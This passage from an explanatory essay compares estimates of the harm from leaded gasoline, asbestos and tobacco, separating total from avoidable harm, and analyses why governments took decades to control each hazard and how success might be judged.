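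Lead also does the most damage per microgram at low levels, so halving a high exposure prevents less than half of the damage. And exposure doesn't always stop when sales do, since asbestos stays in ceilings and lead stays in city soil. For those two hazards, adding up yearly sales until the ban puts the end of exposure too early.

Latency causes a further problem if conditions improve during the wait. Factories tend to become less dusty over the decades, so when researchers measure the harm from the old dust, the owners can reply that today's dust is much thinner and probably safe. Nobody can check that claim for another 20 to 40 years. The European Environment Agency, in its history of asbestos, calls this gap the "latency lacuna". Montague Murray gave a British committee this kind of reassurance in 1906. At a New York conference in 1964, researchers who had followed the workers in Richard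 Doll's factory suggested that its special dangers to life had possibly been "completely eliminated". Few of those workers had spent the 20 or 25 years in the cleaner conditions needed to test this.

### Total harm and avoidable harm

Most published estimates measure total harm, meaning all the illness, death or lost ability that researchers attribute to a hazard. Avoidable harm is the part that earlier control would have prevented. Andersen and Clubb use the same idea in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, where they treat the cost of doing nothing as equal to the benefits proper controls would have brought.

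To estimate avoidable harm, an analyst has to choose a date when a government could reasonably have acted and a substitute or restriction it could have used, then subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. In the example above, total exposure was 436 units with a ban in year 50 and 102 with a ban in year 30, so the earlier ban would have avoided 334 units. If half of the product's uses had no workable substitute in year 30, a ban on the other half would have avoided only 167.

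These choices leave room for disagreement. A critic who assumes that refiners could have switched to alcohol in 1925 will calculate far more avoidable harm from leaded gasoline than someone who thinks there was not enough alcohol available. The total harm is easier to agree on, but it is a poor measure of the harm caused by delay, because some people would have died of asbestos even if every government had acted on the first good evidence.

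### How researchers arrived at 824 million lost IQ points

The best-known estimate of the harm from lead in the United States comes from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022). The paper estimates how much lead Americans alive in 2015 had in their blood as small children and how it affected their intelligence.

They started with the government's national blood survey, which had tested 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. They sorted the children into seven groups, from below 5 micrograms per deciliter to 30 or more, and calculated the share of the country's children in each group each year. They filled most gaps in the survey by drawing a straight line between the years on either side.

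There was no national blood survey before 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier lead levels from records of leaded gasoline consumption, which go back to 1933. They used the years with both kinds of data, 1976 to 1993, to fit an equation linking each year's gasoline consumption to the share of children in each blood-lead group. They then used the equation to estimate those shares for 1940 to 1975.

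Next they multiplied these shares by the number of people from each birth year who were still alive in 2015. They estimated that just over 170 million people, or 53.5 percent of the population, had at least 5 micrograms per deciliter in early childhood, a level that American health authorities in 2015 considered high for a child. About 54 million had at least 15.

In the last step, McFarland and his colleagues used the pooled international study of 2005 to convert lead exposure into lost IQ points. They took the middle value of each group, worked out the loss at that level, multiplied it by the number of people in the group and added up the results. The total was 824,097,690 points, an average of 2.6 per person. The about 20.8 million Americans born from 1966 to 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points each, or some 123 million points in total.

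The method is not precise enough to support a nine-digit figure. McFarland and colleagues' table shows that about 116 million of the 170 million people were born before 1976, so the blood lead levels of roughly two-thirds of the exposed group were predicted rather than measured. The predictions are right only if gasoline use and blood lead moved together before 1976 as they did afterwards. The researchers defend this assumption with evidence from many countries that blood lead rose with gasoline use by about as much as it later fell. They also think blood tests understate the damage, because the tests miss much of the lead a child has absorbed over several years.

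The estimate covers lead from every source, although press reports often attribute all of it to gasoline. Children also took in lead from paint, water pipes and food cans, and the calculation does not separate these sources. Gasoline was the largest source for most of the period, but the equation predicts that 13 percent of children would still have had 5 micrograms or more without any leaded gasoline. The real share may have been larger, because the equation attributes the whole improvement to the decline in leaded gasoline, including the part that came from lead-free cans and paint.

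The total also leaves out everyone who died before 2015 and everyone born before 1940, so it does not cover the full loss from lead in the twentieth century. It does not isolate the loss from gasoline either. The researchers did not estimate how much harm was avoidable, since they did not compare what happened with a history in which refiners had stopped using lead in 1926 or 1965.

The same three researchers applied the method to mental health in 2024, using "mental illness points" instead of IQ points to estimate the extra symptoms lead had caused. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* puts the number of Americans who lost some well-being at 151 million. Aaron Reuben compared the effect on most of them to a low-grade fever, which makes life a little harder without sending anyone to a hospital. The article attributes this harm to leaded gas, but the calculation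 starts from the same kind of blood data, so the caution about other sources applies here too. Many of the 151 million must also be among the 170 million, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

### What leaded gasoline cost Europe

Andersen and Clubb estimate the cost of leaded gasoline alone. Each IQ point a child loses reduces lifetime income by about 2 or 3 percent, and from this they price the damage at 1.50 euros for every gram of lead that cars emit in cities. European gasoline contained about a gram of lead per liter until the 1970s, and they calculate that this was costing countries in today's European Union 4 to 6 percent of their yearly economic output. They left out heart disease, so the true cost would be higher. But the price per gram is for city air, so the percentage is too high if they also used it for fuel burned on country roads.

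The answer also depends on how much a euro of income in 40 years is worth today. Economists usually value future money less than present money, and they call the yearly reduction the discount rate. Andersen and Clubb used 1.4 percent. The US Environmental Protection Agency used 10 percent in the 1980s and got 8 cents per gram, while a European study that did not discount at all got 5.90 euros. These estimates come from different years and currencies, but most of the gap does not come from different estimates of the harm lead does. A parent who thinks a child's future matters as much as the present will find the undiscounted figure the most natural.

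### Why estimates of lead deaths differ so much

Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), two economists working for the World Bank, estimated in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* that lead killed 5.5 million adults through heart and blood-vessel disease in 2019. Bjorn Larsen told a reporter that when they first saw the number, "we didn't even dare to whisper" it. The Global Burden of Disease study, a project run from the University of Washington that estimates what people die of and why, had put the number for the same year at about 850,000.

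The two estimates differ mainly in which mechanisms they count. Lead raises blood pressure, which causes heart attacks and strokes, and the Global Burden of Disease researchers counted only deaths caused this way. But lead also appears to harden the arteries and harm the heart in other ways. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used American data on how often people with more lead in their blood die of heart disease, whatever the mechanism. WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure* describes this as applying a model built on American data to the whole world.

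No death certificate lists lead as the cause of a heart attack, so researchers estimate the share of deaths that would not have occurred without it. If lead multiplies everyone's risk by *R*, that share is:

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

At 5 micrograms per deciliter, about the average in poor and middle-income countries, the American data give an *R* of about 1.5. Lead would then cause a third of heart deaths at that level. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimate about 30 percent worldwide. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year* finds the data compatible with any *R* from 1.1 to 1.9, which would put the share at 5 micrograms anywhere from 9 to 47 percent.

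Roy Harrison, an air-pollution expert at Birmingham University, called it "a huge jump of faith" to apply an American survey worldwide. People with more lead in their blood may also differ from others in diet, income or smoking, and these differences may not be the same in Bangladesh as those researchers adjusted for in the United States. Harrison also noted that the blood lead levels for many developing countries are themselves estimates. In Medical Xpress' *Lead poisoning causes far more death, IQ loss than thought* (2023), he called the result "simply an interesting hypothesis" for now. Richard Fuller, who runs the antipollution group Pure Earth, replied in the same article that surveys in poor countries mostly find higher lead levels than those used in the model, so the true toll could be higher.

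The Center for Global Development tested the number against a study of American racetracks, where cars went on using leaded fuel long after ordinary drivers had stopped. More racing meant more lead in local children's blood and more deaths among older people. The center's calculation suggests that 5 micrograms per deciliter would double the risk of dying from heart disease, an even larger effect than Larsen and Sánchez-Triana assumed. The center concludes that their figure is "big, but not implausible". This support is limited, because the calculation starts from an assumed rise in average blood lead of perhaps a tenth of a microgram per deciliter and multiplies its effect by fifty.

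Michael Brauer, who led the lead estimates for the Global Burden of Disease study, also questioned the 5.5 million figure, but his own project's estimate has since risen much closer to it. *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project's estimate of all deaths from lead rose from 0.53 million in 1990 to 0.90 million in 2019. A preliminary figure for the next edition was 1.57 million. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* gives the latest estimate, for 2023, as 3.5 million deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease. Lead exposure did not quadruple between 2019 and 2023, so nearly all of that increase must come from a change in how the researchers count deaths. Lead now ranks eighth among the causes of death they track, up from 18th.

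The main report of the 2023 Global Burden of Disease study (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) ranks risks by the years of healthy life lost to them. Smoking ranks third and lead exposure tenth.

These death tolls cover lead from all sources and don't show how much of the harm came from gasoline. By 2019 hardly any country still sold leaded gasoline for cars. When Pure Earth tested 5,000 samples of food and consumer goods in 25 developing countries, it found a lot of lead in metal pots, ceramic dishes, paint, cosmetics and toys. Careless recycling of car batteries is another source. Still, some of the people who died in 2019 were certainly carrying lead from old exhaust, because bone holds it for decades. Columbia Public Health reports that lead in bone seems to predict heart disease better than recent exposure does.

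Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019, with 95 percent of the loss in poor and middle-income countries. This is close to the American total, which built up over several generations. They put the combined cost of the deaths and the lost IQ at $6 trillion, or almost 7 percent of the world's economic output that year. MDedge gives the range as $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion. More than three-quarters of the cost comes from the deaths, so any doubt about the estimate of 5.5 million deaths applies equally to the $6 trillion.

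### Asbestos deaths and the Dutch ban that came 28 years late

Workplace exposure to asbestos caused an estimated 233,710 deaths in 2023, according to Global Burden of Disease data in slides published by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (2025), a campaign group. Lung cancer accounted for 195,542 of these deaths and mesothelioma for 25,664. Most of the rest were from cancers of the ovary and larynx. The slides also cite a higher estimate of 305,000 deaths a year, which includes people exposed outside work.

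Mesothelioma is fairly easy to attribute to asbestos, which causes most cases. Lung cancer is harder because a tumor caused by asbestos looks like one caused by cigarettes, and many patients were exposed to both. American insulators who smoked died of lung cancer at about 53 times the rate of people with neither exposure. Without asbestos, their rate would have been 11 times that baseline, so asbestos was necessary for 79 percent of their lung cancer deaths. Without cigarettes, it would have been 5 times the baseline, so smoking was necessary for 91 percent. The percentages add up to 170 because many of these deaths required both exposures. Adding the world's asbestos deaths to its tobacco deaths therefore counts some people twice.

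Differences in how lung cancer deaths are estimated also explain why older forecasts now look so low. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected about 250,000 mesotheliomas in the European Union over the next 35 years, and 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths of all kinds. World Commerce Review's *Asbestos: a time bomb that needs to be defused*, citing Global Burden of Disease data for 2019, gives about 90,000 deaths a year. At that rate, deaths in the EU would exceed the whole 35-year forecast in less than five years. The EU gained many members in between, but a bigger reason for the gap is that the forecast allowed for at most 0.6 other deaths per mesothelioma, while the worldwide data for 2023 have more than seven lung cancers per mesothelioma. The true ratio may lie between the two, in which case the forecast was too low and the current estimates are too high.

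The Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993, provides one good example of avoidable harm. The health ministry expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and a cost of 67 billion guilders. In a 1999 study for Greenpeace, H. Heerings estimated the effect of a ban in 1965, soon after most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. According to the European Environment Agency, he found that the earlier ban would have meant 34,000 fewer victims and saved 41 billion guilders, or about 19 billion euros, in building and compensation costs.

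On these figures, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 65 percent of the harm. The other 18,600 people would still have become victims, mostly because they had already breathed the dust by 1965 or would have been exposed to it later in existing buildings. The model counts victims until 2030, 37 years after the actual ban.

The estimate has weaknesses. Greenpeace wanted asbestos banned, and the study assumes that a complete ban was feasible in 1965. The agency says that substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and that some, such as the mineral-wool insulation in many American oil refineries, were in use in the 1940s and 1950s. A realistic Dutch ban in 1965 might have exempted a few products for some years and prevented somewhat less harm. But the case for controlling the dust was already good in 1930, and a country that acted then would have prevented more.

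A fair calculation should also subtract any lives that asbestos saved. One writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theater fires in the 1870s and 1880s. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, argued that asbestos might save more lives than it could possibly endanger. It offered little evidence that no other material would work, and where a safe substitute existed, most of those lives would have been saved without asbestos. It is harder to say the same of brake linings, which worried the American court in 1991.

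### Tobacco deaths, and the deaths that control prevented

The World Health Organization estimates that smoking kills 7.2 million people a year, according to Rajzer, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*. That is about 30 times the occupational toll from asbestos. The estimate rests on the same reasoning as the one for lead, with an allowance for the people who don't smoke. If a share *p* of the population smokes, and smoking multiplies the risk of a disease by *R*, the share of deaths due to smoking is:

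*p*(*R* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

In a country where half of adults smoke and smokers have 10.8 times nonsmokers' risk of lung cancer, this gives 4.9 ÷ 5.9, so smoking causes 83 percent of lung-cancer deaths. Researchers repeat the calculation for heart disease, stroke and many other illnesses and add up the results. These estimates are more reliable than those for lead because *R* is large and many cohort studies agree on it.

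WHO estimated in 2008 that tobacco had killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. This total is rougher than a yearly figure, because few countries recorded both smoking and causes of death reliably before 1950. Epidemiologists often use a country's lung-cancer rate instead to estimate how heavily its people had smoked.

The United States has better records. In 2014 the biostatistician Theodore Holford and his colleagues reconstructed the smoking habits of each American generation and estimated that smoking caused 17.7 million early deaths between 1964, the year of the surgeon general's report, and 2012. They also estimated that 8 million more people would have died early if smoking had continued along its earlier path, with no warnings, taxes or smoke-free laws.

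Control prevented those 8 million deaths, so they are not avoidable harm, which means deaths that happened but that earlier control would have stopped. Some of the 17.7 million deaths were avoidable in this sense. The United States could have raised cigarette taxes or required clear warnings in the 1950s, since neither needed a new invention. But many of the people who died after 1964 had already smoked for decades, and a tax persuades only some smokers to quit. The number of avoidable deaths must therefore be well above zero and well below 17.7 million. A much narrower estimate would require another model like Holford's, with the laws moved to earlier dates.

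### The estimates compared

The table marks each estimate as total or avoidable harm. "All sources" means the figure includes lead from paint, pipes, cookware and other sources as well as gasoline. The rows overlap and use different units, so they cannot be added.

| Estimate | What it covers | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 824 million IQ points | Lead, all sources; Americans alive in 2015 | Total |
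| 170 million people | Lead, all sources; Americans alive in 2015 with a high level in early childhood | Total (exposure) |
| 151 million people | Lead, all sources; Americans who lost some well-being | Total |
| 4 to 6 percent of yearly output | Leaded gasoline; IQ damage in EU countries until the 1970s | Total |
| 850,000 deaths | Lead, all sources; worldwide in 2019, through blood pressure only | Total |
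| 5.5 million deaths | Lead, all sources; worldwide in 2019, all heart and blood-vessel disease | Total |
| 3.5 million deaths | Lead, all sources; worldwide in 2023, latest Global Burden of Disease figure | Total |
| 765 million IQ points | Lead, all sources; children under five worldwide in 2019 | Total |
| $6 trillion | Lead, all sources; worldwide deaths and lost IQ in 2019 | Total |
| 233,710 deaths | Asbestos at work; worldwide in 2023 | Total |
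| 305,000 deaths a year | Asbestos at work and elsewhere; worldwide | Total |
| 250,000 to 400,000 deaths | Asbestos; EU over 35 years, forecast in 2001 | Total |
| 90,000 deaths a year | Asbestos; EU in 2019 | Total |
| 52,600 victims, 67 billion guilders | Asbestos; Netherlands, 1969 to 2030 | Total |
| 34,000 victims, 41 billion guilders | Asbestos; Netherlands, if the ban had come in 1965 instead of 1993 | Avoidable |
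| 7.2 million deaths a year | Smoking; worldwide | Total |
| 100 million deaths | Tobacco; worldwide in the twentieth century | Total |
| 17.7 million deaths | Smoking; United States, 1964 to 2012 | Total |
| 8 million deaths | Smoking; United States, 1964 to 2012 | Neither (prevented by control) |

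## Why control took decades

Much of this harm came after qualified people had warned of it. One explanation for why governments waited is that sellers delayed them by paying for research, disputing unwelcome results and lobbying against rules. A competing explanation is that the evidence was uncertain and the products were useful, so waiting was often reasonable. Uncertainty explains a good deal of the early delay, especially for lead, but much less of the later delay, because governments with access to the same studies acted decades apart.

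### The causes compared

Governments responded to tetraethyl lead faster when its harm was visible. New York City banned leaded gasoline within days of the deaths of five workers at the Bayway plant in 1924, but the United States set no health-based limit to address the unseen damage from exhaust until 1973. Asbestos and tobacco also do most of their damage slowly, and there is strong evidence that this delayed control in all three cases.

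Politicians also gain little from acting against slow harm. The 2013 slides for *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency project, make the general point that the costs of acting come soon, are easy to calculate and fall on particular companies, while the benefits come late and are shared by everyone. *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)* dates Denmark's asbestos ban to 1980 and cites a forecast that Danish mesothelioma deaths would peak in 2015. A minister who voted for the ban would probably have retired before the deaths began to fall.

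Sellers' control of research mattered most for lead. The physiologist Yandell Henderson refused to join tests General Motors was funding because he thought the question urgently needed an unbiased investigation. Soon afterward he lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil, according to Needleman and Gee. Asbestos companies controlled some of the early cancer research, but government inspectors had already published the evidence on lung scarring. Sellers' control of research does little to explain the delay over tobacco after 1950, since Doll and Hill worked with public money and published their findings.

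In all three cases the public had to prove harm before the seller had to stop. In the 1980s the British government asked a scientific panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing obvious harm to British children. Erik Millstone, writing in Needleman and Gee's history, argues that the panel would have answered quite differently if ministers had asked for the lowest level at which any effect appeared. In 1982 the government had also set the blood lead level that called for action at 25 micrograms per deciliter, after a survey had found that nearly everyone was already below it. The US Congress was even more lenient with tobacco, exempting it from both the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

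Companies wanted to protect their sales, and governments often had reasons to protect them too. In 1954, health minister Iain Macleod accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer, but he also wrote privately that the welfare state depended on smoking because tobacco taxes brought in so much money. Needleman recalled a DuPont scientist explaining over dinner and wine why the company had not developed a safer additive than lead. Its economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so it would not risk $100 million on research. This account rests on one man's memory, but it fits the company's behavior.

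The victims' lack of power explains more of the delay in controlling asbestos than in controlling tobacco. Miners and insulation workers had little say over what they breathed, and AIHA (2023), an American association of workplace-health specialists, writes that many workers in India today neither know the risk nor have the power to resist it. Small children, the main victims of lead, couldn't lobby anyone. But smokers in 1950 included doctors, newspaper editors and much of the British cabinet, who had plenty of power and mostly did not want to use it against cigarettes.

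The three products also differed in their substitutes. In 1933 American military tests found that gasoline with 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly like leaded gasoline, but the government never published the report. Ethyl refused to supply wholesalers who sold alcohol blends until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1940. By then Agrol, a Midwestern blend that 2,000 gas stations had once sold, had already failed. Agrol cost dealers a penny more to handle than leaded gasoline, so Ethyl's pressure was probably not the only reason it failed.

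Asbestos was harder to replace because it had more than 3,000 uses, according to *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans*. It was also cheap, partly because its makers did not pay for most of the illness it caused, and the low price discouraged work on alternatives. Smokers needed no new material to quit, though many needed help with nicotine withdrawal.

### The theory of manufactured doubt

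Three books argue that companies deliberately produced uncertainty to delay control. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace-safety agency, took the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from the 1969 cigarette-company memo. He describes consulting firms that obtain the data behind a worrying study and reanalyze them, changing the assumptions until the effect disappears. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a few prominent American physicists through several disputes. Frederick Seitz, for example, helped a cigarette company distribute research money and later disputed global warming. Oreskes and Conway think these physicists acted mainly because they feared government regulation as a step toward socialism. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, argues in *Golden Holocaust* (2011) that ignorance, like knowledge, has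 causes, and that the cigarette companies deliberately created it.

A company can use this method without anybody lying. Suppose 10 percent of people get a certain illness, and a product raises that to 15 percent among its users. In a study of 20 users, there is about a 40 percent chance that two or fewer will be ill, which is no more than expected without the product. In a study of 200 users, the chance that 20 or fewer will be ill is only about 3 percent. A company that wants reassuring results would therefore do better to pay for ten studies of 20 people than for one study of 200. About four of the ten will find no excess illness, and the company can publicize only those. The philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner have simulated this kind of selective sharing on a computer and found that it can mislead policymakers even while the scientists themselves reach the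 right answer.

The theory that companies delayed control by casting doubt on research fits tobacco best. In 1958, four years after the tobacco companies published their "Frank Statement", only 44 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking caused cancer. The theory fits lead and asbestos less well. The lead industry mostly claimed to be certain that its product was safe, and for decades there was hardly any independent research to cast doubt on. The asbestos companies of the 1930s preferred to keep quiet, and only later spent heavily on arguing that chrysotile was safe.

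Critics object that doubt may not have been the main obstacle. By 1968, 78 percent of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer, yet 37 percent of adults still smoked in 1974. If the public and Macleod could believe the science and little still changed, then addiction, tax revenue and jobs must account for part of the delay.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody can reliably tell harmful dissent from useful dissent, and that campaigns against doubters may silence honest ones. They also think many seemingly scientific disputes are really about values, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit. Nicolas Nierenberg and two colleagues argued in 2010 that Oreskes had misread a 1983 climate report by a committee that Nierenberg's father had chaired. Many historians in this field have also worked for one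 side in court. Proctor has often testified against cigarette companies, while other historians have testified for them that the public already knew the risks.

The cigarette companies' own files describe such a campaign, so these objections don't cast doubt on its existence, but they do make its effect hard to measure. Nobody knows how much sooner Americans would have quit smoking without it.

The table rates the evidence that each cause actually lengthened the delay, which is a stricter test than whether the cause was present.

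| Cause | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or statistical harm | Present; strong | Present; strong | Present; strong |
| Research controlled by the seller | Present until the 1960s; strong | Partly present; moderate, mainly for cancer | Partly present; weak after 1950 |
| Manufactured doubt | Partly present; moderate | Present, mostly later; moderate | Present; moderate |
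| Burden of proof on the public | Present; strong | Present; strong | Present; strong |
| Profits, jobs and taxes | Present; strong | Present; strong, especially where there were mines | Present; strong |
| Victims with little power | Present; moderate | Present; strong | Mostly absent at first; weak |
| Missing or unprofitable substitutes | Partly present; moderate | Present for some uses; strong at first, weaker later | Mostly absent; weak |

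If we study only slow cases, a condition that is also present in fast ones can look like a cause of delay. The chemicals that thin the ozone layer also did invisible harm, earned large profits and had defenders. In 1975 one British professor said that the only thing to have accumulated was "a number of theories". Yet governments agreed to limit those chemicals in 1987, 13 years after the first scientific warning. One difference was that the largest producers expected to make money from the replacements. This is some reason to give profits and substitutes more weight than doubt alone when explaining why control took so long.

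### How much of the delay was honest uncertainty

Clinical evidence that lead harmed children existed by 1943, when the Boston doctor Randolph Byers and his colleague Elizabeth Lord described 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning, nearly all of whom went on to do badly at school. Our World in Data, a research website, dates the first clinical studies showing toxic effects to 1969, which is too late. In its version of the rival explanation, people worried about leaded gasoline in the first half of the century but had no real empirical evidence. Still, the children in the 1943 study had swallowed much more lead than a typical child breathed in from traffic, so a fair-minded official in 1950 could have doubted that exhaust was harming ordinary children.

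But some uncertainty lasts only because nobody tries to end it. Needleman's study of milk teeth needed a chemical test for lead, an intelligence test and a few thousand children. All of these were available in the 1930s, but there was no funder without a stake in the answer.

Bradford Hill, Doll's partner in the smoking studies, proposed in 1965 that the evidence needed for an action should depend on the burden it would impose. He thought relatively slight evidence was enough to withdraw a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence was enough to replace a workplace oil that probably caused cancer. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up the cigarettes they enjoyed. By this standard, Britain had enough evidence to control asbestos dust in every trade by 1930. The evidence on smoking was strong enough by the late 1950s, or by 1964 at the latest. It is harder to date when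 the evidence on lead was sufficient, but it was at least fair once Patterson showed in 1965 how unnatural modern exposure was. Honest uncertainty could therefore excuse several decades of delay on lead, a decade or so on tobacco and very little on asbestosis.

Hill's approach also depends on a good estimate of costs, and estimates of the cost of removing lead were often too high. Probe International (2011), a Canadian campaign group, reports that unleaded gasoline cost North American drivers about 2 cents a liter more than leaded, roughly half of what Canadian economists had forecast. In Germany, the feared economic cost turned out to be insignificant. However, removing lead did pose real practical difficulties. According to an EPA guide, some governments that had already decided to remove lead held back because they did not know how the change would affect their refineries and older cars.

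Waiting would also be wise if most early warnings were mistaken. The European Environment Agency's project examined 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and judged only 4 of them to be false alarms. Critics of regulation therefore often choose bad examples, but how often warnings in general are false is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Countries that acted early and late

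Countries with access to the same journals phased out leaded gasoline decades apart, so uncertainty was probably not the main cause of delay. Japan was selling unleaded gasoline by 1972, after a scare about lead in the blood of people who lived beside a busy Tokyo crossing, and by 1981 less than 3 percent of its gasoline contained lead. National Geographic dates Japan's complete ban to 1980 and Our World in Data to 1986. New Zealand ended sales of leaded gasoline in 1996 and Algeria in 2021.

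New Zealand is the best-documented case of a rich country that was slow to control leaded gasoline. Its gasoline contained more lead than any other country's in 1974, when a government advisory council asked for a reduction. Officials replied that the country first needed its own survey of blood lead, and the company that supplied the lead additive agreed. When an opposition member proposed a law on unleaded gasoline in 1982, members of the governing party told him that New Zealand was known for the purity of its air. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* also blames weak government. The health department had no specialist in environmental epidemiology, and no single agency was responsible for the problem. The country's only refinery had meanwhile bought equipment that limited how much unleaded gasoline it could make.

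Western European countries are an even closer comparison because they shared much of their law as well as their science. By 1995 unleaded gasoline had more than 80 percent of the market in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, but less than 30 percent in France, Greece and Portugal. The main reasons for the difference were taxes that made leaded gasoline more expensive and the number of cars with catalytic converters. Switzerland banned the lead additive in 1925 but allowed it again in 1947, although the medical evidence against it was no weaker.

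Countries with asbestos mines usually closed them before they banned the mineral. Australia's last mine closed in 1983, 20 years before its national ban. Italy's closed in 1990, two years before its ban. Canada's stopped work in 2011, and the next year the government dropped its opposition to listing chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention. Medical knowledge changed little between the closures and these policy changes, but fewer jobs were at stake. Brazil is an exception, since its Supreme Court banned asbestos while a mine was still working, though that mine has stayed open.

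Countries also seem to need visible victims before they ban asbestos. Bahk, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Why some, but not all, countries have banned asbestos*, found an average of 4.59 mesothelioma deaths per million people in countries with bans and 1.83 in countries without. The second number is probably far too low. Kameda, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Asbestos: use, bans and disease burden in Europe*, looked at the 53 countries in the World Health Organization's European region. The 19 without a ban had used nearly two-thirds of the region's asbestos between 1971 and 2000, but accounted for only 123 of the region's 71,686 reported mesothelioma deaths. Most of the 19, including Russia and Kazakhstan, reported none. Poor diagnosis may have delayed bans there, or governments that wanted to protect their mines may have preferred not to count the deaths.

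Control can begin before a ban, which is easier to pass when an industry is already shrinking. Nishikawa, Takahashi and colleagues (2008), in *Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma, Historical Patterns of Asbestos Use*, found that asbestos use had usually started to fall before a country banned it. Between 1983 and 1995, countries that banned it early cut their use about twice as fast as those that banned it later, but countries that never banned it cut their use slightly faster than the late group.

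The effect of treaties is similarly hard to judge. *Implementation of National Policies for a Total Asbestos Ban*, by Lin, Chien and colleagues, found that countries that had ratified two relevant treaties took 8.9 years on average to ban asbestos, compared with 16.9 years for the others. But governments that already wanted a ban were probably more willing to ratify the treaties, so the treaties may not explain the whole difference.

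### What ended the delays

Independent measurement came first in all three cases, but it rarely ended a delay by itself. Patterson and Needleman ended the lead industry's control over the evidence. Needleman could do so because the federal government had begun paying for research on lead and children around 1970. A lawsuit forced a decision. NRDC, an American environmental group, sued the EPA in 1972, and in October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to decide whether to limit lead for health reasons. The EPA issued its health rule that December.

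In the United States, substitutes and lawsuits had cut asbestos use long before the ban, and court-ordered disclosure later weakened the cigarette companies. Some of the same lawyers worked against both industries, and they clearly applied what they had learned from asbestos to tobacco. Ron Motley of South Carolina had used the asbestos makers' letters against them before he represented states against the cigarette companies.

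Rules made for other purposes sometimes reduced exposure to lead. Several European countries restricted lead in indoor paint from 1909 on, mainly to protect painters, and this also protected children. The United States did not do so until 1971. Similarly, catalytic converters were introduced to cut other pollutants, but they required unleaded gasoline because lead ruins them.

Luck clearly affected when controls came. Patterson came across lead pollution by accident, lead happens to ruin the platinum in catalytic converters, and someone chose to send the Brown & Williamson papers to a professor who would publish them. But luck may not have been necessary. Germany made its early cuts to lead in gasoline on scientific advice, years before it wanted the converters, and the United States could have done the same. An institution also had to make use of each lucky event, and in 1925 no federal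 agency had the power to do so.

The best evidence of learning is that countries that began removing lead later did so faster, often with one very large cut within two years. According to Health Policy Watch, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002, when the United Nations campaign against it began. One briefing, which put the loss from leaded gasoline at 1.2 percent of Benin's yearly output, was enough to persuade the country's environment minister. By then other countries had shown that unleaded gasoline worked, and refiners sold it everywhere. But Innospec, the last major producer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

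Asbestos use has not ended in this way, although governments know at least as much about its dangers. Several countries, rather than one company, still produce it, and they can still block a listing under the Rotterdam Convention.

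## Whether "eventually managed" counts as success

An optimist can accept that governments acted decades late and still say that people eventually managed all three hazards, at least in many countries. Whether these cases count as successes depends on the rule used. Under the *end-state rule*, a hazard is a success if it is under control today, however long that took. Under the *timeliness rule*, it is a success only if it was controlled within a stated number of years after there was adequate evidence of harm. Under the *harm rule*, success depends on how much avoidable harm people suffered before the hazard was controlled.

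### The three rules applied

The timeliness rule needs a starting date and a deadline. The starting dates in the table are 1930 for asbestos, 1964 for smoking and 1965 for lead, by which time the evidence was good enough to justify the burden of acting. The deadline is 20 years later, which gives refiners and builders plenty of time to change their equipment and materials.

| Rule | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | Tobacco |
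|---|---|---|---|
| End-state | Pass everywhere for ordinary cars; fail for piston aircraft | Pass for new asbestos in about 70 countries; fail elsewhere and in many old buildings | Arguable pass in a few countries, such as Britain; fail in most |
| Timeliness, 20 years | Pass in Japan; narrow fail in the United States | Fail; even Denmark's ban on insulation took 42 years | Fail in Britain and the United States |
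| Harm | Poor; exposure peaked after the evidence was adequate | Poor; most Dutch victims were probably avoidable | Poor, though nobody has a precise estimate |

Only leaded road fuel clearly passes, and worldwide it passes only the end-state rule. Even applying that rule to tobacco requires deciding what "under control" means when adults may still buy the product. If it means fewer than one adult in ten smokes, the United Kingdom passed in 2025, but the world is far from it. The share of people using tobacco has fallen by 27 percent since 2000, according to BMJ Group's *Tobacco industry “fighting back” with new nicotine products, WHO warns*, but nearly one adult in five still uses it. UN Geneva (2025) attributes more than half of the worldwide decline to South-East Asia.

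The end-state rule also has a logical weakness, which is that without a deadline no hazard can ever fail it for good. Someone can always say that people have not yet managed Russian asbestos or Indonesian cigarettes.

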